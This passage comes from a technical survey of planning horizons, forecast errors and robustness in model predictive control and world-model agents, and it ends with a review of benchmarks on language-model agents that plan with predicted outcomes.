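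In the spinning task, the return collapsed even though prediction errors did not grow exponentially. Between 3 and 20 steps, the squared error became 16 times as large, so the distance between the predicted and real features became about 4 times as large, while the number of steps grew by a factor of 6.7.

The longer horizon also brought little benefit. With *HaM-World*'s discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate has a weight of 94% after 6 steps and 82% after 20. The 20-step planner therefore depended on the value estimate almost as much as the 6-step planner did, but applied it to a less accurate final state.

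Prediction error may not explain the whole decline. The planner examined the same number of action sequences at every horizon, although a 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions to choose. Part of the decline could therefore come from a less thorough search, which would lower the return even with a perfect model. The model also learned from sequences of only 8 steps, which may have favoured short plans. The best horizon might be longer with a model trained on longer sequences.

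A planner with a horizon of 20 uses rollouts 20 steps ahead to choose its next action, and in the spinning task it failed even though it replanned at every step. *HaM-World* concludes that a planner which observes the real state at every step does not need accurate rollouts 20 steps ahead. This is true of a planner with a horizon of 6, which does not plan that far ahead.

### Choosing the horizon state by state

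If the best horizon depends on the size of the errors, an agent could adjust its horizon as conditions change. The stylised formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose L is 1.1 and the one-step error is 0.1 half of the time and 0.3 the other half. The best fixed horizon is 9 steps, with an average loss of 6.6. An agent that always knew the current error and switched between 12 and 6 steps would have an average loss of 6.3, only about 4% less. The gain is small because the loss, like the battery's revenue, changes slowly near the best horizon, but it would be larger if the errors varied more widely.

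Gonzalez and colleagues choose the horizon based on the agent's current state. Their rule minimises the sum of two penalties. One is the squared distance between the plan's final state and the target, which usually shrinks as the plan gets longer. The other is the extra control cost that forecast errors would cause over the plan, which grows with its length. Finding the best horizon requires solving the planning problem once for every possible length, which is too slow while the system is running. They therefore compute the best horizon in advance for a grid of states and train a small neural network to supply the horizon for any state.

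In a simulated test of the method, a controller pushed an object towards a target position while an outside force disturbed it. The controller began with a horizon of 42 steps and reduced it to 12 as the object approached the target, because a short plan was by then enough to get there. When forecast errors were assumed to grow faster, the rule gave shorter horizons.

The adaptive controller performed about as well as one with a fixed horizon of 40 steps and clearly better than one with 10. It therefore saved computing time, but the test showed no harm from the long fixed horizon. The rule may also give distant errors too much weight. Its second penalty measures the harm from carrying out the entire plan with wrong forecasts, but the controller replanned every 10 steps.

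An agent can also adjust its planning horizon to the accuracy of its recent predictions, looking further ahead when they have been good and less far when they have been poor. In *Adaptive Time Horizon Optimization in Model Predictive Control* (2011), Droge and Egerstedt study a controller that has to follow a moving reference signal, such as a human operator's commands. The controller doesn't know where the signal will go next, so it predicts this from the signal's recent course. It chooses the horizon length Δ that minimises the prediction error accumulated over the past Δ seconds plus a penalty of ρ/Δ for short horizons, where ρ is a weight that the designer sets.

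Droge and Egerstedt compared three ways of measuring the past error. The controller can compare the prediction it made Δ seconds ago with what happened, apply its current prediction method from that earlier point, or run its current prediction backwards from the present. On three test signals, these methods beat the best fixed horizon in eight of nine comparisons. Running the prediction backwards gave the best result on all three signals.

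The comparison used hindsight on both sides. The researchers picked the best fixed horizon after trying different ones, and they tuned ρ for each signal to match the performance of a controller that knew the whole signal in advance as closely as possible. Neither is possible before the signal arrives. The method also assumes that the near future will be about as predictable as the recent past. If the human operator suddenly changes course after a steady stretch, the controller has its longest horizon when its predictions fail, and it shortens the horizon only after the errors appear.

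## Corrupted forecasts and how planners are protected against them

An agent that adapts its planning horizon to its recent errors, as Droge and Egerstedt's controller does, can still be unprepared for a sensor that suddenly fails or an attacker who falsifies a forecast. The pattern of the errors, as well as their size, affects how much return the agent loses.

### Four kinds of forecast error

Independent noise makes some forecasts too high and others too low, and each error is unrelated to the others. A persistent bias pushes all forecasts in the same direction, as when a weather service always underestimates cloud cover. Rare gross errors are large mistakes among mostly accurate forecasts, as when a broken sensor reports zero. An adversary chooses the errors and can put them where they do the most harm.

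*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deliberate manipulation from failures that arise without an attacker, such as those caused by incomplete data. The survey cites attack studies for six stages of a system's operation, from its training data to later model updates.

A planner that copes with random errors may still be easy to attack. The agent with one stored unit chooses wrongly only if its forecast for day three is more than 6 too low. Random errors with a standard deviation of 3 cause this mistake about 2% of the time, but an attacker who can lower the forecast by 7 can cause it every time.

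### Bias and noise in the water tank

In the water-tank controller, errors of the same average size can do unequal harm. The controller's action depends on a weighted sum of its forecasts. If every forecast is too high by 1, the action shifts by the sum of the weights. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, they partly cancel, and the typical shift is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average loss per step is (1+P) times the squared shift.

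The table gives the results for q = 0.01, where pumping is expensive and the weights fade by only about 10% per step.

| Forecasts used | Shift from a bias of 1 | Typical shift from noise | Loss per step from bias | Loss per step from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.054 |
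| All future steps | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 0.055 |

Bias and noise cause equal losses when the controller uses only the current forecast, but bias causes 20 times as much loss as noise when it uses all future forecasts. The controller then keeps making room for water that never arrives, and the tank settles 10.5 below its target instead of 1 below. Going from one forecast to all of them multiplies the loss from noise by 5.5 and the loss from bias by 110. With q = 1, where the controller corrects deviations quickly, the factors are only 1.2 and 2.6.

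However, if the inflow really is 1 at every step, a short-horizon controller that uses only the current forecast fails to prepare for later inflow and loses 0.90 per step.

Rare large errors can look harmless in accuracy statistics. Suppose one forecast in 100 is wrong by 10, in a random direction, and the others are exact. The average absolute error is 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the noise in the table, but the average loss is the same as for the noise because loss grows with the square of the error. If a fault instead makes every forecast in a plan too high by 10 at one step in 100, the average loss is 1.11 per step, as much as from the persistent bias. For this controller, errors are most harmful when all the errors within a single plan are in the same direction, even if they don't last.

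An attacker who can change each forecast by at most 1 can do no more damage to the tank than the constant bias does. But if the limit applies to the average squared error over 20 forecasts, the attacker can concentrate the error on the forecasts with the largest weights. With q = 1, this triples the shift and makes the loss about nine times that from a constant bias. With q = 0.01, the weights are more equal, and the attacker gains only about 30%.

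### Planners with corrupted forecasts

In the battery simulations, where the added errors persisted from hour to hour, larger errors favoured shorter horizons. Nguyen also compared horizons, with random errors in the disturbance forecasts. With the strongest noise, regret was lowest at a horizon of 20 steps and tended to be higher at 30 to 100 steps. The shortest horizon, 10 steps, was too short to control the system well.

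Nguyen's neural network produces a different kind of error. It predicts the data for each future step from that step's time alone, so it repeats the same wrong forecast until the step arrives, much as a biased forecaster would. The table shows the regret after different amounts of training.

| Training steps | Horizon 10 | Horizon 20 | Horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 727 | 3,073 | 260 billion |
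| 50 | 26.9 | 31.7 | 35.4 |
| 200 | 40.3 | 42.2 | 45.2 |
| 500 | 52.6 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 50,000 | 35.9 | 2.2 | 0.08 |

The shortest horizon did best with a poorly trained network, but with a well-trained one, the longest horizon had a regret almost 500 times lower than the shortest. The 10-step planner did slightly better after 50 training steps than after 50,000, so most of its regret probably came from ignoring the future beyond its horizon. Persistence may not be the only reason long horizons did badly with the poorly trained network, which also mispredicted the dynamics and costs.

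Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, simulated a temporary attack on the forecasts used by a robot following a moving target along an unknown path. The robot had forecasts for five steps at a time. They were perfect for the first third of the 200-step run. In the middle third, Li added large errors to them in two of every five steps, then stopped. During the attack, the cost of ordinary model predictive control rose so sharply that Li describes the controller as unstable. A controller that assumed no future disturbances was unaffected because it never used the forecasts.

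Li calls these errors adversarial, but drew them at random and scaled them to a fixed size. An attacker who searched for the most harmful errors might do more damage. The comparison also provides little evidence about myopic agents, because the controller without forecasts still accounts for how its present action affects later costs, and Nguyen's shortest horizon was 10 steps.

### Limiting rollouts and penalising disagreement

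One protection is to plan only as far as the predictions seem reliable. A common way to judge this is to train several world models on the same data from different random starting points. The models usually agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are sparse. A system can stop a rollout when the disagreement exceeds a limit, or it can continue but subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

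r − c·U/Ū.

Here U is the spread of the models' predictions for a given state and action, Ū is the average spread over the recorded data, and c is the strength of the penalty. Both methods assume that the models disagree where they are wrong.

Ni and colleagues measured how much these protections lower agents' scores. Their agents use rollouts to learn a policy, not to plan when they act, so the results apply only indirectly to planners. The standard version uses 100 models, no penalty and the most permissive limit on disagreement. The table shows average scores when they changed one setting at a time.

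| Tasks | Standard version | Penalty, c = 0.2 | Penalty, c = 5 | Rollouts stopped at the 90th percentile | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 22.5 | 65.9 |
| Locomotion, 9 other datasets | 64.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 16.7 | 59.8 |
| Moving objects, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 1.9 | 32.6 |
| Mazes, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 32.7 | 28.8 |

Outside the mazes, stopping rollouts early hurt performance more than any other protection, because the agents' value estimates were inflated. A mild penalty made no difference on the first set of locomotion tasks but ruined performance in the mazes. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

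The comparison favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it. Competing methods with built-in caution also did well, and the best averaged 83.6 on the first locomotion set and 73.3 on the second, more than the standard version.

A simpler example from the same study shows how penalties can reduce an agent's earnings. An agent plays 100 rounds, choosing one of two slot machines each time. The recorded data cover only the first machine, which pays 1 half of the time. The models disagree about ten times as much about the second machine, so an agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement never tries it. If the second machine always pays 1, this agent earns about 50 instead of nearly 100. An agent trained without the penalty tries the second machine a few times and returns to the first if the second turns out to be worse.

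### When the models agree but are wrong

Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose five models predict the inflow into the tank, and all were trained on records of a dry season. Each underestimates the inflow by 1 and has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the five predictions reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to about 0.45, but the average is still 1 too low. The spread between the models reflects only their independent errors, so adding more models trained on the same records would not reveal the bias.

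In Ni and colleagues' HalfCheetah test, disagreement among the models tracked accumulated error well, but not closely enough to rule out the models agreeing on a wrong prediction. Scores fell in all four groups of tasks when the researchers used 5 models instead of 100, which suggests that small sets of models represent uncertainty less well. This evidence is indirect, because with more models the agent also trains on a wider variety of predicted futures.

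Other warning signals can be wrong too. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) monitor a robot with a learned value estimate that should show when the robot has stopped making progress. For about the first three seconds, the signal indicates trouble even in runs that later succeed. The researchers therefore start with a high alarm threshold and lower it over time. This prevents false alarms but makes the monitor less sensitive to real problems at the start.

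### Keeping plans close to known behaviour

A planner can also avoid unreliable predictions by considering only plans that resemble the recorded data. This limits model exploitation. The method works only if a good plan exists near the data and the model is reliable there. If the model is also accurate farther from the data, the planner misses any better plans there.

Crosby and colleagues use this method to correct an existing robot policy. When the monitor raises an alarm, the planner takes the policy's proposed next actions and searches for a better sequence similar to them. In the simulated tasks, a sequence has 10 steps with 6 numbers each, not counting the gripper command, which the planner leaves unchanged. The planner varies these 60 numbers in 13 combinations, rather than independently. The combinations account for 98% of the variation in the recorded actions, so joint movements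 that often occurred together in the data also change together in the plans. After a short correction, the policy resumes control.

The existing policy succeeded in 98.0% of attempts on a standard set of ten tabletop tasks. When the researchers varied the starting positions of the robot and the objects, its success rate fell to 72.6%. Adding the monitor and planner raised it to 81.5%. On a real robot arm with a different policy, success rose from 40% to 60%. These gains come from the whole system, including the monitor and the decision to intervene only briefly. Crosby and colleagues say the restricted search reduces the exploitation of model errors but does not eliminate it.

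### Planning for the worst case or for many scenarios

A planner can represent its uncertainty as a set of possible worlds, such as several price forecasts or several learned models. Worst-case planning, which control engineers call robust planning, chooses the policy with the best result in the least favourable world:

max over π of [min over m of J(π, m)].

Here J(π, m) is the return of policy π in world m. Scenario planning instead gives each world a probability and maximises the average return. For example, the standard version of Ni and colleagues' agent trains on rollouts from 100 models and treats each model as equally likely.

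The two methods can lead to opposite decisions about the stored unit. Suppose the agent can sell it for 10 today. Tomorrow's price will be 14 or 9, and the price on day three will be 20 or 4. All four combinations are equally likely, and the agent will learn both prices tomorrow.

| Price tomorrow | Price on day three | Sell today | Wait, then choose the better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
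| 14 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 9 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The scenario planner waits and receives 15.75 on average. The worst-case planner sells today because waiting could bring only 9. It gives up 5.75 on average to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the prices turn out to be 14 and 20, it receives 10 less than it could have, the same shortfall as the myopic agent.

The worst-case guarantee holds only if the set contains the world that occurs. If the planner wrongly assumes that tomorrow's price cannot fall below 12, it waits and may get only 9. A larger set makes the guarantee more reliable but usually leads to more cautious choices. Scenario planning also depends on the probabilities. If the last row of the table were certain, waiting would be a mistake.

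Scenarios help here because the agent can react to what it learns. But in the water tank, the best action depends only on the average forecast, so planning for many inflow scenarios would lead to the same action as planning for their average. A bias shared by all the scenarios would remain.

### How much weight to give a forecast

A controller doesn't have to choose between following its forecasts and ignoring them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, multiply the effect of the forecasts on the action by a trust weight λ between 0 and 1. For the tank, this gives

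u = −P/(1+P) × [x + λ(ŵ₀ + ŵ₁/(1+P) + ŵ₂/(1+P)² + …)],

where ŵ_k is the forecast for k steps ahead. The controller reacts fully to the measured level x for any λ, but it prepares for future inflows only as far as it trusts the forecasts.

Let F be the typical size of the adjustment that perfect forecasts would call for, and let E be the typical error in the adjustment based on the actual forecasts. If the error is unrelated to the true inflows, the average loss is proportional to

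λ²E² + (1−λ)²F².

The first term is the loss from trusting wrong forecasts, and the second is the loss from underusing correct information. The table shows the loss relative to that of a controller that ignores forecasts.

| Trust weight λ | Perfect forecasts | E = F | E = 3F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Best value for each column | 0 (λ = 1) | 0.5 (λ = 0.5) | 0.9 (λ = 0.1) |

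Reducing trust slightly lowers the loss from large forecast errors and keeps almost all the benefit of perfect forecasts. With λ = 0.9, the controller keeps 99% of that benefit, and its loss from forecasts with large errors falls from 9 to 7.3. With λ = 0.5, that loss falls to 2.5, but the controller keeps only 75% of the benefit.

Li and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for linear systems with many state variables and quadratic costs. They assume that the controller knows the dynamics exactly and that only the disturbance forecasts are uncertain. They measure performance by the competitive ratio, the controller's cost divided by the lowest possible cost J* with perfect knowledge of the future. For a fixed λ, it is at most

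1 + M × min{λ²ε/J* + (1−λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W/J*}.

Here ε is the total squared forecast error, weighted by its effect on the actions. W is the same sum computed from the forecasts instead of their errors, and M and C are constants that depend on the system. With perfect forecasts, ε is zero, so the excess over 1 is at most M(1−λ)²/C, which is zero at λ = 1. At λ = 0, the excess is at most M/C however bad the forecasts are. For any λ above 0, the guarantee weakens as the forecasts get larger, because a very large forecast can cause a very large action.

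If the size of the error were known in advance, the trust weight that minimises the first expression would be J*/(J* + Cε). With that weight, the bound would rise with the error at first and then level off at 1 + M/C.

Li and colleagues also describe a simpler rule that follows the forecasts until their accumulated error reaches a threshold, then ignores them. With a small enough threshold, this rule is optimal for perfect forecasts and nearly optimal for the worst ones. But it stops using forecasts after a tiny error, so it gains almost nothing from good but imperfect ones. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) notes that forecast-based algorithms in general can have the same weakness, since the best trade-off between perfect and very bad forecasts may not protect against small errors. One-max search had this problem until Benomar and colleagues smoothed the acceptance threshold.

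### Learning the trust weight

Since the size of future errors is unknown, Li and colleagues have the controller reset λ at each step to the value that would have worked best on the disturbances and forecasts so far. The method's guarantee weakens when disturbances or forecasts vary a lot over time, because the best value for the past may then be wrong for the future.

The researchers tested the adaptive controller on a simulated charging station that stores energy in batteries. The controller must choose how much energy to buy before the arrivals of electric cars are known. One test used arrivals and energy demands from a real charging network's records for a day in 2018. The researchers added errors to the forecasts and compared the adaptive controller with several fixed trust weights. At each error level, it performed nearly as well as the best fixed weight. In another version with regular,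 artificial arrivals, the competitive ratio of each fixed weight rose in proportion to the forecast error, while the adaptive controller's ratio levelled off.

Li extended the method to nonlinear systems with constraints. This version blends the forecasts with safe default values and updates the trust weight from past errors. A controller that plans k steps ahead has to wait k steps before it can check a complete forecast. The upper bound on its loss includes a term with the same form as the lowest losses in the trust-weight table, E²F²/(E²+F²), but here E measures the error of the forecasts and F the error of the default values. This term is zero for perfect forecasts and never exceeds F².

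In the simulated attack, the trust weight fell quickly to almost zero. The adaptive controller's costs stayed close to those of the controller without forecasts, and its total cost over the whole run was the lowest of the four controllers tested. For linear systems, Li also presents a matching lower bound and says that no controller can do better by more than a constant factor. But the proof covers only controllers with a fixed trust weight, so it does not rule out a better controller of another kind.

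The guarantee for constrained systems relies on the strong assumption that any action that keeps the system within its limits under one possible set of conditions does so under all of them. It also requires the controller to learn the true values after the delay, without measurement error.

A trust weight is a crude remedy for a persistent bias because halving λ halves the effect of the forecasts' accurate part along with the effect of the bias. The tank controller can work out each past inflow from the change in level, so it could instead subtract the average recent error from new forecasts. This would remove a constant bias with little extra work, but it would not help against an attacker who changes the direction of the errors.

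All of these methods learn how much to trust a forecast from feedback on repeated decisions, so they cannot help the agent that has one stored unit and sells only once.

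## Language-model agents that plan with predicted outcomes

A language model such as GPT-5 can also plan. An agent built on one receives a task in words, such as finding headphones under a certain price, and acts by clicking on web pages, calling software tools or typing commands. Its predictions are usually text, so their errors are harder to measure than errors in a price forecast.

### Written plans and simulated outcomes

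Some agents write a complete plan before they act, listing the steps and the tool to call at each one. Such a plan depends on many predictions, most of them unstated. If step three searches for flights and step four books the cheapest one, the plan works only if the search succeeds, the results include prices and the flight still has seats.

Other agents predict outcomes explicitly. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts the immediate result of each, and a scoring rule selects the best. In *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), Chae, Kim and colleagues built an early agent of this kind after finding that agents without such predictions made mistakes like repeatedly buying a non-refundable flight ticket. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) used a language model's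 existing knowledge of websites to simulate and score the results of an action. Later systems often predict something narrower. *Seer* (2026) predicts how a tool will respond to a call, and *Lookahead-R* (2026) predicts whether a call will succeed, how long it will take and how useful it will be.

In these agents, the world model can predict the wrong page, or the scoring rule can give a higher score to the worse of two correctly predicted pages. Like CriticJEPA, these agents also need good candidates to choose from.

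### Prediction errors and execution errors

An agent makes a prediction error if it expects a button to save a draft, clicks it, and the button sends the message instead. It makes an execution error if it knows which button saves the draft but accidentally clicks the one beside it. Better predictions would prevent only the first error.

A falling success rate on longer tasks does not show which kind of error is responsible. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly 95% of the time, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. It then completes about 60% of ten-step tasks (0.95¹⁰) and 36% of twenty-step tasks (0.95²⁰). A myopic agent with equally reliable steps would have the same success rates, so the decline is not evidence that planning amplified a wrong prediction.

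The agent completes considerably more tasks when it can repair errors. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, it completes 78% of the ten-step tasks. If it can retry every failed step once, and the retry is as reliable as the first attempt, it completes 98%.

Models differ in how well they recover from errors. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 cases in which an important tool's output was replaced with an error and a substitute tool was available. GPT-5 switched to the substitute 76% of the time, and the older GPT-4o did so 42% of the time. If all the errors in the ten-step example were tool failures of this kind, recovering at these rates would raise the chance of success from 60% to 89% for GPT-5 and to 75% for GPT-4o.

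### Looking ahead when every outcome is known

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested planning without errors in the predicted transitions. In the main tasks, an agent answers questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which a film might link to its director and the director to a birthplace. The agent starts at something named in the question and follows one link at a time. The researchers gave it a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer.

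They compared four ways of choosing the next link:

- Step-by-step choice follows the link with the best immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far.
- Lookahead follows each candidate link for two steps and adds up the scores.
- FLARE, the paper's own method, runs a tree search three steps deep, asks a language model to compare whole paths, takes one step and plans again.

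The researchers also identified traps, which are first moves that score well but put the answer out of reach or much farther away. The first three result columns are averages over three sets of questions. The last column is accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions, averaged over two agent designs and four models from 2024 (two versions each of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o).

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Correct answers |
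|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Looking ahead kept agents on a correct path for longer and made recovery more likely. Beam search compared more paths than step-by-step choice but ranked them by the same short-sighted scores, and it chose traps even more often. When the researchers forced a correct first move, all the methods performed about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all failed. Most of the difference between the methods therefore came from the first decision.

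They also tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. With GPT-4o mini, a step-by-step agent succeeded on 61.3% of 200 tasks, and FLARE succeeded on 77.8%. An agent that used tree search but committed to whole plans reached 73.5%. FLARE's lead over that agent is consistent with a benefit from replanning, but it is only about nine tasks and could be due to chance.

These environments are deterministic, so the same action always has the same result. The graph tasks are also fully structured, and the planner simulates actions with the true links, so it predicts their results correctly even when its scores are wrong. The graph experiments therefore show how much an agent can lose by ignoring later steps, but provide no evidence about what happens when a language model mispredicts those steps.

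A planner whose predictions are exact can still miss rewards because it looks too few steps ahead, which is called truncation loss. Wang, Wu and colleagues construct tasks in which every reward lies one step beyond the planner's view. In a task of T steps, a planner that looks k steps ahead can miss ⌊(T−1)/(k+1)⌋ rewards, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a 31-step task, that is 10 rewards when looking 2 steps ahead and 5 rewards when looking 5 steps ahead.

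### Choosing one to three actions in advance

*Agent Planning Benchmark* tests models without giving them the outcomes of the actions they plan. In one test, a model sees the beginning of a task, including everything the tools have returned so far, and must state the next one, two or three actions. If it must state more than one, it has to choose the second without seeing the result of the first. Another language model judges whether the answer is correct.

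The table shows results for five of the twelve models, with 300 cases per column. The last column is calculated from the first and gives the success rate for three actions if each succeeded independently at the single-action rate.

| Model | One action | Two actions | Three actions | Three actions, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 81.3% | 63.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3% | 83.7% | 70.3% | 64.3% |
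| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.3% | 61.0% | 45.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 59.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 60.3% | 35.0% | 21.0% | 22.0% |

Correctness fell for all twelve models as they had to choose further ahead, by roughly as much as a constant error rate would produce. GPT-5 fell from 87.3% to 67.3%, close to the calculated 66.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell furthest below its calculated figure, scoring 50.7% instead of 56.5%. The calculation is rough because the three-action cases may be harder or easier in other ways, but the results give little sign that a wrong first action makes later ones worse.

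The test also measures the actions a model chooses instead of the outcomes it predicts. A model can predict a tool's output correctly and still choose the wrong next step. Sun and colleagues point out that the benchmark does not model how likely each result of an action is.

Writing a complete plan in advance was harder than choosing the next few actions. GPT-4o was correct in 57.6% of the short-range cases but wrote a correct complete plan in only 19.5%. For GPT-5, the figures were 77.4% and 74.5%. Adding irrelevant tools reduced GPT-5's success by 22.0 percentage points on complete plans and by 6.7 points on short-range choices.

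A further experiment measured how much a better plan improves the result. On 200 tasks in τ²-bench, a test environment for conversational agents, a model wrote a plan and carried it out. In a second condition, the model revised the same plan using criticism from Gemini 3 Pro before carrying it out. The method of execution was the same in both conditions.

| Model | Plans judged correct, before → after revision | Reward without a plan | Reward with first plan | Reward with revised plan |
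|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The share of plans judged correct almost doubled, but the reward rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. Agents evidently succeeded with many flawed plans, or failed despite sound ones. The revision may also have done more to make the plans fit the judging criteria than to improve them. In either case, the number of errors in a written plan is a poor measure of how much those errors reduce the reward.

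### Why agents fail on longer tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied failures during execution, using more than 3,100 runs they collected from GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, robot-manipulation and database tasks. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that completes it, so a simple task counts as short even if an agent needs 50 attempts. They then lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one.

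The researchers sorted failures into seven categories: problems with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, accumulated earlier mistakes, limited memory, and forgotten constraints. As tasks became longer, planning and memory failures became dominant.

These categories do not separate prediction errors from other errors. A database agent that deletes its backup before it has finished moving the data makes a planning error. It may have mispredicted the result, or it may have put the steps in the wrong order without predicting anything. An agent that wrongly believes a table has a certain column makes a false assumption about the present, which can lead to a wrong prediction about its next query. One run can also belong to several categories.

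A language model assigned most of the labels. On 40 runs labelled by people, its agreement with them was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.61. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but they describe what went wrong and do not show that a better prediction would have prevented it.

### Changing the quality of the predictions

A direct test would add errors of increasing size to one agent's outcome predictions and measure how often the agent completed its tasks, as *Not All Errors Matter* did on a small grid. The 2025 and 2026 experiments on language-model agents come close but omit part of this test.

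*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) compared two world models on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent proposed five actions, the world model predicted the page each would produce, and the agent picked one. One of the world models, BehR-WM, is designed to preserve the consequences that matter for the agent's choice.

| Agent | No lookahead | First world model | BehR-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 24.0% | 25.5% |
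| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 26.0% | 26.5% |

Adding lookahead raised the success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points, while changing the world model added only 0.5 to 1.5 points, which is too little to establish that the second model was better for planning. Part of the gain from lookahead may come from proposing and comparing five actions, which the agent without lookahead did not do.

Predictions can also lower performance. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), agents using two existing methods often did worse than agents without a world model. The paper's own method uses records of past mistakes to improve its predictions, and it can withhold a prediction when the world model's confidence is low. With one agent on ALFWorld, success was 26.1% without a world model, 24.6% when the agent always received predictions and 27.6% when it received only high-confidence ones. These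 percentages match 35, 33 and 37 successes in 134 tasks, so chance could explain these differences. But withholding uncertain predictions improved or matched the result in all eight combinations of agent, model and environment.

The clearest change in accuracy comes from Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. They used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and the rules then determine the next board. To predict the result of its own orders, an agent has to predict the other players' orders as well:

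P(next board | own orders) = Σ P(others' orders | own orders) × P(next board | all orders).

The sum covers everything the other players might do, and each probability also depends on the game so far. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on recorded games and tested it with and without access to the other players' actual orders. It predicted the entire next board correctly in 65.1% of cases with the orders and 20.8% without them. In the phases when units move and fight, it did so in 30.8% of cases with the orders and 1.8% without them. Larger models and longer histories narrowed the gap only slightly.

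The less accurate predictions were also less useful for choosing actions. Plans did better in the model than under the real rules. As the agent compared more candidates, the predicted gain grew but the real gain did not, as expected from the optimizer's curse. This is good evidence that missing information about other players harms planning. The experiment does not show how the loss grows with the size of the error, because it compares only two levels of information, and no real player could have the higher one. Despite their errors, the same models helped agents learn when used to generate imagined games for training.

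### Changing the depth of the simulated search

*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied how many steps an agent looks ahead. In each rollout, the agent proposes actions and the world model predicts the resulting states. The agent reviews the rollout for progress and problems before choosing its real action. On ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, the predicted states became less accurate as the rollout got longer, and task success was highest at three steps.

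This result matches the trade-off between truncation loss and decision loss, but it does not isolate the effect of prediction errors. With a longer simulation, the agent sees more of the future but also has more text to interpret. Running the agent with the true states at every depth would show how much of the decline after three steps comes from wrong predictions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore let the agent choose how many steps to imagine each time, including none. In one version, the agent learns this choice from rewards, with a penalty for every imagined step, so it may stop early to save computation as well as to avoid errors. A simpler, untrained version succeeded on 35.7% of ALFWorld tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 17.1% for a standard step-by-step agent. However, *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* used different language models, and the untrained version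 is one of the two methods that often did worse there than no world model. The benefit of imagined steps evidently depends on the agent and the world model.

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) compared search depths of one, two and three steps on five tasks, with four candidate actions at each step. Depth three had the highest average return on three tasks and depth one on the other two, but the uncertainty was too large to rank the depths. On one household task, for example, the returns were 5.5 at depth one and 21.0 at depth three, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, but the margin of error at depth three was 229.
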